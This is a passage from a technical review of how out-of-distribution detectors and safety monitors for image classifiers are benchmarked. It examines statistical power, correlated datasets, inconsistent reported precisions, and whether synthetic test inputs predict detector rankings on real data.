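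Adding a few datasets would hardly affect the statistics. With 83 datasets instead of 79, the Nemenyi test's critical difference would fall from 0.37 ranks to 0.36. The mix of datasets matters much more. Novelty, the one category where the classifier can never be right, accounts for 3 of the 79 datasets. If one monitor always came first on novelty and another always came last, this would move their mean ranks apart by only 0.08, which is too little for a test on all 79 datasets to detect.

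Testing novelty separately would not help much. With three datasets, the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided Wilcoxon test is 0.25. The Nemenyi test's critical difference would be 1.9 ranks, and the largest possible difference is 2, so two monitors would differ significantly only if one came first and the other last on every dataset.

A better way to set the proportions is to start from the application. In their later survey, Ferreira and colleagues advise testers to do a safety analysis first and make sure the test covers every threat they find. For a car, that might mean many more unknown objects and fewer kinds of noise.

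### Seventy-nine datasets or about six?

Of the 79 datasets, 76 are distorted versions of only two base datasets, 38 from each. The critical difference of 0.37 ranks would make this a fairly sensitive comparison only if the datasets were independent. For several assumed correlations between versions of the same base, the table gives the effective number of datasets, calculated with the formula, and the critical difference that the Nemenyi test would have with that many independent datasets.

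| Assumed correlation | Effective number of datasets | Critical difference (ranks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.68 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 76 datasets are equivalent to about six independent ones. One monitor would then have to beat another by 1.32 ranks, and the largest possible gap is two.

Correlated datasets usually lead a test to find too many differences. This test found no differences between the monitors, so correlation can't explain the result. But the datasets are equivalent to only about six independent ones, so one monitor could still be much better than the others without the test detecting it.

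With only two base datasets, even a consistent lead may not be statistically significant. Suppose one monitor led another by an average of 5 points on the traffic-sign datasets and 3 points on the CIFAR-10 ones. A t-test on those two averages would give a p-value of 0.16.

The monitors' average ranks could also be close because different monitors won in different categories. Averaging would then hide significant differences within each category.

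### Altered training images in the test

The group distorted every image in each base dataset, so 80% of the distorted images were altered versions of images the classifier had trained on. The group took its ID images only from the 20% that the classifier had not seen.

This probably made the monitors look worse. Outside-the-box stores the network's responses to the training images in its boxes, and the response to a slightly brightened training image may stay close to the stored one. Brightening a new photograph by the same amount could move the activations further from the boxes. The monitor would then miss more distorted images in the benchmark than in use, where every image is new. This effect would be strongest at the low intensity, which half of the 76 datasets used.

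If the test used all of these images, it also had five OOD images for every ID one, so 83% of its images were OOD. A monitor that raised alarms at random would then have a precision of about 0.83, so a precision of 0.80 would be worse than guessing. The novelty datasets don't have the problem with training images, because their OOD images come from a different collection.

### Precisions that don't fit together

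A reader can check a results table without access to the data. The first section gave the formula for precision in terms of a detector's two rates and the share of OOD inputs, π. Solving it for π gives

π / (1 − π) = (precision / (1 − precision)) × (FPR / TPR)

All monitors tested on the same dataset should give the same π. Take two monitors with made-up results:

| Monitor | TPR | FPR | Precision | Implied share of OOD inputs |
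| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 44% |

These rows can't describe the same test, because one implies that 67% of the inputs were OOD and the other implies 44%. The benchmark's published results have this problem on the dataset that pairs German signs with CIFAR-10 images, where no single share of OOD inputs is consistent with the precisions and rates reported for both ALOOC and ODIN.

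The precisions may not fit the formula because each is an average of two precisions, one for OOD inputs and one for ID inputs, which many programs can report. Alternatively, the two monitors may have run on different numbers of images, one row may treat ID as the positive class, or someone may have copied a number incorrectly. The precisions are a poor basis for comparing the two monitors until someone recalculates them from the four counts, which is possible because the group released its code.

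### A second test, two years later

In *SENA* (2023), Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues corrected several of these weaknesses while testing a new monitor, also called SENA. They ran 38 experiments: 16 with new classes, 16 with distortions and 6 with attacks. They distorted only test images and counted an alarm as correct if the classifier's answer was wrong, whether or not the image was OOD.

The benchmark set each distortion's severity by its effect on the classifier, whose MCC had to fall below 0.8 but not below 0.2. This avoids penalising monitors for accepting harmless changes, but it also leaves out the mild distortions that a classifier handles well, where false alarms do the most damage.

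Outside-the-box is the only monitor that appears in both studies. The other three monitors were maximum softmax probability, Max-Logit and Energy, all based on the classifier's output. The group excluded methods that use information from the test data, and gave ODIN's original paper as an example.

SENA builds a separate monitor for each class. It works as follows:

1. Collect the activations of all training images of the class, and separate those that the classifier got right from those it got wrong.
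2. Keep a set of typical correct images, equal to about 10% of the training data, from the region where correct activations are densest.
3. Measure the distances between these typical images, and their distances to the misclassified ones.
4. Find the range where the two sets of distances overlap, and set the threshold at the mean of the distances in that range plus one standard deviation.
5. In use, raise an alarm if a new image's average distance from the typical images exceeds the threshold.

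If the classifier made no mistakes on a class during training, the threshold is the largest distance between two typical images. No step needs out-of-distribution data.

The table shows each monitor's MCC, averaged over the published results in each category.

| Category | Outside-the-box | SENA | Energy | Max-Logit | Maximum softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New classes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
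| Distortions | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Attacks | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Outside-the-box had an MCC of at least 0.20 in every experiment, compared with 0 for guessing. So the earlier conclusion that monitors do no better than chance does not hold for this monitor in general. The change can't be attributed to any one correction, because the group also used larger networks for the colour images, different datasets and a different definition of a correct alarm.

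Part of the gap between the monitors may come from how their thresholds were set. The group set the thresholds for the three output-based monitors by finding the value that best separated right from wrong answers on the training images. A well-trained classifier makes few mistakes on those images, so there is little data for tuning the threshold. Outside-the-box and SENA have their own rules for when to raise an alarm. A comparison by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, could have shown whether the output-based monitors had worse scores or just worse thresholds.

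#### The base datasets still matter

For the two categories with 16 experiments each, the group compared monitors using Wilcoxon tests and treated the experiments as independent. But the distortion experiments again came from only two base datasets, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, with eight distortions of each.

The group concluded that outside-the-box was the best monitor for distortions. Its lead over SENA comes entirely from the house numbers, where its MCC was 0.15 higher on average. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.01 lower. A Wilcoxon test on all 16 differences gives a p-value of about 0.05, but the better monitor differs between the two base datasets. With attacks, SENA did better in all three experiments on CIFAR-10, and outside-the-box did better in all three on house numbers.

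These results allow a rough check on the correlation of 0.3 assumed above. The difference between outside-the-box and SENA on distorted images has a correlation of about 0.5 within a base. The difference between outside-the-box and Energy shows no sign of a positive correlation. Two bases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the contrast shows that the effective number of datasets can depend on which two monitors the tester compares.

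The published average ranks contain another small inconsistency. The mean ranks of five monitors should add up to 15, but those for distortions add up to 13.1. If the ranks are recalculated from the published MCC values, with tied monitors given the average of their ranks, outside-the-box still comes first, but with a mean rank of 2.0 instead of 1.6. SENA's mean rank becomes 3.0 instead of 2.5, about level with Energy and Max-Logit.

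### Which conclusions survive?

The 2021 finding about the harm from false alarms has the most support. It came from unaltered images, so neither the number of datasets nor the altered training images affect it. The later study found a related problem on distorted images, where outside-the-box and SENA both cancelled many correct answers, although they scored better overall than the other monitors. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this happens because, even among ordinary training images, the activations behind wrong answers can be very similar to those behind right ones. When they are, a monitor that relies on distance between activations either misses errors or rejects correct answers.

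The "no better than random" result applies only to three monitors with particular thresholds, tested on a small network and on datasets that probably put them at a disadvantage. The lack of a significant difference between the monitors does not justify treating them as interchangeable.

Starting with Guérin and colleagues, the group mostly judged monitors by how well they found the classifier's errors. In 2026, Dario and colleagues still described OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding those errors, although they kept an OOD monitor.

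The other change was to test the whole vehicle, with SiMOOD. Ferreira writes in *Safe AI for autonomous vehicles* that the group built it because scores on a set of distorted images can mislead when some of the images cause no failure. Besides searching for hazards, a tester can use SiMOOD to apply chosen alterations and watch what the car does, according to slides from ANITI (2023), a French AI research institute. That use resembles the 2021 benchmark, except that the results also include the car's behaviour.

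## Do results on synthetic inputs predict results on real ones?

Testers use synthetic inputs to support a conclusion about real ones: if detector A beats detector B on made inputs, A will also beat B on the unfamiliar inputs that a system meets in use. There are three versions of this inference, from the most demanding to the least:

- The scores agree, so an AUROC of 0.90 on made inputs means about 0.90 in use.
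- The scores differ, but the detectors come in the same order.
- A detector that fails the synthetic test will also fail in use, although one that passes may fail too.

Detectors can get the same scores on synthetic inputs as on real ones only if the two sets are equally hard. The detectors' ranking can still match if the synthetic inputs are easier or harder, as long as the difference doesn't favour one detector over another. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats a matching ranking as the minimum that a synthetic benchmark must achieve.

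Predicting failure requires far fewer assumptions. If a detector accepts black frames in a test, and cameras sometimes produce black frames, then the detector will accept some in use. The tester doesn't need to know how common black frames are or whether the test covers other hazards. The tester only has to assume that inputs like the missed ones will occur, which is false for some synthetic inputs, such as the noise that a search through a GAN can produce.

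### Real datasets also disagree with each other

Results on one real dataset often don't predict results on another very well, and a synthetic dataset can't be expected to do better. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared four detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD image datasets, and no detector beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis detector came closest, beating each of the others on at least 12 pairs. But when the networks were trained on only a tenth of the data, it beat ODIN on 3 pairs, down from 12.

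Two toy datasets of points on a plane show why the ranking of two detectors can reverse. In each dataset, a straight line separates two known classes. One detector uses the maximum softmax probability, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point.

In the first toy dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the classifier's decision boundary. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so it is more confident about every OOD point than about any ID point. The softmax detector has an AUROC of 0, and the distance detector has an AUROC of 1. In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, so the softmax detector's AUROC is 1. The distance detector's is only 0.325, because the ID points are widely scattered and a few lie beside the OOD points. The classifier is perfectly accurate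 on ID test points in both datasets, so its accuracy can't be used to choose between the detectors.

Something similar happens with medical images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans. On OOD images fairly close to the ID data, Max-Logit averaged an AUROC of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, while ViM averaged 0.81. Detectors that rely on activations tended to do better on medical images, while those that rely on class scores did better on ordinary photographs.

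One cause is similar to the problem in the first toy dataset. When a classifier of surgical instruments answered "grasper", its average probability was 79% on ID images but 94% on images from robotic surgery, which shows different instruments. Any detector that treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity will tend to rate these images as more familiar than the ID ones.

Gutbrod and colleagues used only real images, so the results failed to carry over because the subject changed, not because the data were artificial. Results on a synthetic set made from the right kind of scan could predict a medical detector's performance better than results on real photographs of animals and furniture.

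### Corruptions and natural shifts

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a related task, predicting a classifier's accuracy on shifted, unlabeled data. It tested ten prediction methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the method's ranking of the models by accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking.

| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods, out of ten |
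| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 9 |
| TinyImageNet-C | artificial corruption | 2 |
| NICO++ | background | 9 |
| PACS | artistic style | 5 |
| iWildCam | camera location | 0 |
| CelebA | rare combination of sex and hair colour | 0 |

Most methods worked on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images that earlier studies favoured, and far fewer worked on most natural shifts. There were exceptions, since nine methods also worked on the natural backgrounds of NICO++ and only two worked on the corrupted TinyImageNet images.

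The worst failures came from a kind of shift that blur and noise can't reproduce. In CelebA's training photographs, nearly all the blond people are women, so classifiers learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and confidently label blond men as not blond. One of the best prediction methods, COTT, had a correlation of 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and −0.83 on CelebA, where it ranked the models almost in reverse.

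In the published figures, COTT's correlation averages 0.91 over the four corruption datasets and 0.54 over the other 25. The rankings of the ten methods on the two groups partly agree (Kendall's τ is about 0.5), and the same three methods lead on both. Someone who tested only on corruptions would have greatly overestimated how well the leading methods do on the other datasets, but would still have chosen a good one.

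### Direct measurements of rank agreement

Few studies have directly compared how detectors rank on generated and real OOD data. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (Fung, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurements. They treated each of 200 bird species and 102 flower species in turn as normal and the other species as anomalies. They made synthetic anomalies from normal images only, either by blending two images with a diffusion model or by copying part of an image to another place in it.

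The table gives Kendall's τ between the ranking of ten networks on synthetic anomalies and their ranking on real ones. "Hardest species" means the real test used only the species hardest to tell from the normal one.

| Synthetic anomalies | Birds, all other species | Flowers, all other species | Birds, hardest species | Flowers, hardest species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended images | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
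| Cut and paste | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Ten networks form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that the two rankings order three pairs differently, and a τ of 0.38 means that they order 14 differently. Blended images therefore predicted average performance well and worst-case performance less well.

These figures use scores averaged over all species, which smooths out a lot of noise. For individual bird species, choosing a network using the blended images gave the best one in 109 of 200 cases, compared with about 20 expected from random choice. The chosen networks had an average AUROC of 0.988, only slightly below the 0.991 from always choosing the best.

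The method did not work for factory products with small defects, where the correlation was not statistically significant. On one collection, MVTec AD, using blended images to choose networks gave an average AUROC of 0.706, while always using the largest network gave 0.733. Real photographs of unrelated objects were no better as substitutes for the anomalies, because nearly every network detected them perfectly and the results could not be used to rank the networks.

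All ten networks used the same nearest-neighbour score. The results therefore show that synthetic images can help choose a network, but not that such images can rank detectors as different as ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance. Fung and colleagues also looked for a mathematical guarantee that the ranking on synthetic images would match the ranking on real ones, but found no useful one.

#### Mild defects were the most useful

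Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) had more success on MVTec AD in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection under Data Scarcity*. They used an image-editing model to add defects at four severities to photographs of intact products. For each product, they chose the version of the PatchCore detector that did best on these images. They scored each choice by its *regret*, the best version's AUROC on real images minus the chosen version's.

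Using the same version for every product gave an average regret of 0.029, even though that version was chosen using the real test data. Choosing versions using only the mildest synthetic defects reduced the average regret to 0.016. Using only one of the stronger defect levels gave 0.024 or 0.025, probably because most versions detect obvious damage, so the test can't distinguish between them.

More realistic defects also lowered regret. In a smaller experiment, regret was 0.038 for a single fixed version, 0.027 with simple programmed defects and 0.010 with the edited images. Pröll and colleagues used a different type of detector from Fung and colleagues, so better defects may not explain all the improvement. The edited images' advantage disappeared when the detector had to outline the defect, probably because the edited regions were larger than real defects.

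*ASBench* (2025) found only weak correlations between standard measures of image quality and detection performance, so how realistic the images look is a poor basis for judging a synthetic set. A tester still needs real anomalies to check results obtained on synthetic ones.

#### The same order of machines, a different order of detectors

*MIMII-Agent* (Purohit, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose sound effects, such as squeaking or rattling, to imitate faults in five types of machine. It then tested how well an autoencoder trained on normal sounds detected 50 synthetic and 50 real faults per machine. The table gives the AUROC when the autoencoder's reconstruction errors are scored by their mean square and by Mahalanobis distance.

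| Machine | Synthetic, squared error | Synthetic, Mahalanobis | Real, squared error | Real, Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gearbox | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Bearing | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Slide rail | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Valve | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The synthetic scores were far too high for every machine except the fan, but the machines ranked in the same order on synthetic and real faults, which is what Purohit and colleagues set out to show. An engineer can therefore use the synthetic scores to see which machines the detector is least reliable for.

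Of the two scoring methods, squared error did better on four of the five machines with synthetic faults, but the Mahalanobis distance did better on four of the five with real faults. With 50 faults per machine, most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a synthetic set that correctly ranks tasks by difficulty may not correctly rank detectors, so a tester has to check the detector ranking separately.

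### What synthetic tests can do that collected data can't

A synthetic test can show at what severity a detector begins to fail. Pröll and colleagues applied their method to a hydropower turbine for which they had 190 photographs, none showing a defect. For synthetic pitting of the kind caused by collapsing vapour bubbles, average AUROC was 0.87 at the mildest level and 0.97 or higher at the other three. Nobody yet knows whether real pitting would give the same figures, but the operator knows to be least confident in the detector when damage is at an early stage.

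Knowing the cause of each anomaly also makes a detector's failures easier to explain. Tyree, Rupp and colleagues (2025), in *phepy*, argue that real datasets often leave it unclear which inputs are OOD, and use three artificial datasets where the answer is known. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.999 when the ID data lay along a straight line and 0.637 when they lay around a wavy circle. The method fits a single Gaussian, which can't describe a ring, so it scores points in the empty middle of any ring-shaped data, real or artificial, as ID.

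Testers can reproduce conditions too dangerous to photograph, as well as faults that leave no data until something has gone wrong. Hodge and colleagues list, for example, a program that reports a temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit, a fault that a tester can reproduce with one line of code.

New synthetic images also can't have been in a network's training data. This is increasingly hard to guarantee for collected images, because many networks are pretrained on huge numbers of photographs from the web. However, the content of a synthetic image may not be new to the network. For example, a pretrained network has probably been trained on many images of sheep before it is tested on a diffusion model's picture of one.

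### Traces of the generator

The most serious objection to generated tests is that generators leave traces in their output. Image-editing models tend to change pixels across the whole picture, even when the instruction concerns one small scratch. Pröll and colleagues therefore restored the original pixels outside the edited region. They also added artificial sensor noise, because edited patches can look cleaner than the photograph around them.

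They then checked for remaining traces by generating 320 images of the turbine without defects. Detectors that respond only to defects should not be able to tell these images from real photographs. The AUROC was 0.583, close to the ideal of 0.5, so traces explain little of the same detectors' 0.98 on generated defects. The check covers only the four detectors tested, and another might be more sensitive to the traces.

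*MIMII-Agent* adds sound effects to generated recordings of normal machines. Part of the gap between its synthetic and real scores could come from the detector responding to signs that the audio is generated, and the paper describes no check for this.

Traces can also favour one detector over another. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) warn in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* that damaging small regions of a scan can bias a comparison. One detector they tested had been trained on scans with artificially cut and pasted regions, which are similar to the images in such a test.

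They also tried a very simple detector that looks only at how many points in a scan have each brightness. Its average FPR@95 was 0.25, better than the 0.31 of the best deep-learning method. A tester can run such a detector on a synthetic set to see whether crude statistics are enough to detect the out-of-distribution inputs. A good score doesn't prove that the generator is at fault, because a different scanner can change the brightness of real scans too.

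### The designer's imagination

A synthetic test covers only what its makers thought of, so how well it predicts real results depends heavily on their background knowledge. When Purohit and colleagues chose sound effects at random instead of matching them to the machine, the order of the five machines mostly reversed, with a τ of −0.6 against the real order. A simple handwritten list of matches preserved the order as well as the language model did.

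Pröll and colleagues had a language model search the literature for typical defects, but the literature rarely describes the first signs of damage. The model therefore had to invent the mild defects by softening its descriptions of severe ones, and the mild defects mattered most for choosing a detector.

### Checking a synthetic set against a small real one

A tester with a few real OOD inputs can use them to find out how far to trust a much larger synthetic set:

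1. Set the real inputs aside before designing the synthetic ones, and don't tune any detector on them.
2. Pass some ID inputs through the generator without adding anything unfamiliar, and check that the detectors can't tell them from untouched ID inputs.
3. Run a varied group of detectors on both sets and calculate τ between the two orders.
4. If there are several real sets, calculate τ between those as well, to see how much agreement is realistic.
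5. Calculate the regret from choosing a detector with the synthetic set.

*Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* (Kang, 2022) makes the comparison described in step 4 for software that finds the same person in images from different cameras. It ran ten algorithms on three real datasets and one synthetic dataset of computer-generated people, whose clothes came from real photographs. The average τ was 0.870 between pairs of real datasets and 0.866 between a real dataset and the synthetic one.

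The scores varied widely even among real datasets. With the same training data, one algorithm's first match was correct in 80% of searches on one real dataset, 23% on another and 52% on the synthetic one. It therefore makes little sense to reject the synthetic dataset just because its scores differ from those on one real dataset.

Kang found no significant difference between the two groups of τ values and concluded that the synthetic dataset was as reliable as the real ones. But with only 9 values in one group and 12 in the other, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

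The number of detectors limits this kind of check. With four detectors, even identical rankings give a two-sided p-value of 0.08. With ten, a τ of 0.51 is significant at the 5% level although 11 of the 45 pairs are reversed, so a significant correlation can still be too weak for choosing between similar detectors. Regret is more informative here because a reversal adds to regret only if it leads to a worse choice.

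The ranking of detectors on a small real set is also uncertain. With 50 OOD inputs and many ID ones, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Detectors that differ by less than that may swap ranks by chance, which lowers τ even if the synthetic set is perfect. Resampling the real inputs shows how much of the disagreement between the real and synthetic rankings could be due to chance.

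Confirming a failure takes much less data. If a detector accepts nearly every synthetic black frame, ten real ones are enough to show whether it fails on those too.

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tests detectors on both synthetic and real street scenes. The synthetic set has 1,000 hidden test images with animals, furniture and other objects pasted in, and the real set has 275 photographs of obstacles on roads. A method that does well on the first set and badly on the second may be detecting the editing. It could also do worse because the real photographs show different streets and smaller objects, so individual images should be checked before attributing the gap to how the synthetic images were made.

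Checking synthetic results against real ones can validate a generator only for the kinds of anomaly in the real dataset. Fung and colleagues used the same diffusion model for birds, flowers and factory products, but it produced good rankings of networks only for birds and flowers. Anyone who uses a generator in a new application has to repeat the check.
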